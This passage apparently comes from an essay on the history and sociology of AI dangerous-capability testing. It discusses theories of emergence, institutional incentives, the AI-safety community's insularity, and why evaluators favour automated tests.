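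Both arguments fit the simplest part of dangerous-capability testing. An evaluator who sees a model break into a simulated network knows that it can do so, whichever theory of emergence is true. The theory matters once the evaluator says what the result means for the next six months. METR needed a trend line for that, and Anthropic's sixfold buffer depended on how steeply ability rises with computation. Companies kept giving models dangerous tasks but changed the buffers and intervals, roughly as Laudan and Hacking would lead one to expect. However, the companies gave other reasons for those changes, so the match does not show that they were following the science of emergence.

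The original case for testing also included several independent reasons. For example, models can have abilities that nobody has looked for, and safeguards can fail after release. These reasons, and the fact that tests are useful however abilities grow, are probably enough to explain why testing continued.

Institutional interest explains why testing continued better than why it began. ARC began testing GPT-4 before any company had a safety framework or any law required evaluations, so those institutions did not yet exist to be protected. By 2026, companies had published frameworks built around tests, EU law required evaluations, and specialist organisations did little besides evaluate models. Companies, regulators and evaluators would all have found it awkward to conclude that the tests were unnecessary. A self-interested company would probably also keep tests that reassure the public and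 drop promises that could stop its business. Anthropic kept its tests and dropped its unilateral promise to pause, although the public reasons it gave may also be sincere.

The community around the tests may also matter. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe a community that shares moral convictions and ways of producing knowledge, and maintains them through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Its members then take jobs in AI companies, universities and policy organisations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on that study to warn of heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and of a monoculture with shared blind spots. It proposes that researchers publish their materials and the results of adversarial testing so that outsiders can check them. Transformer's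 *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly suggests that researchers who built their own intellectual world outside universities avoided some of academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths.

The history of testing shows signs of this closeness. Seven people helped write both of the main policy papers of 2023, and Ajeya Cotra has forecast AI progress, worked at METR and interpreted METR's findings. An idea such as unpredictable emergence could easily spread through such a group faster than the evidence for it. But the group also includes many of the sharpest critics of company safety claims, such as METR.

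Social explanations cannot show whether the ideas are true. Lakatos repeats Popper's story about a social psychologist who studied a physics seminar and reported on its leaders, rallying effects and defensive reactions. When Popper asked what problem the physicists had discussed, the psychologist said he had not listened to the words.

Social research is more useful for explaining why evaluators prefer some kinds of test to others. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviews with 17. They broadly agreed that studies with human participants are valuable, but technical researchers tended to value them less. Cost, doubts about validity, personal preferences and the field's existing infrastructure also held such studies back. Dangerous-capability testing similarly favours automated tests, because developers can repeat them far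 more easily than laboratory trials with novices. That difference would exist whether or not abilities emerged suddenly.
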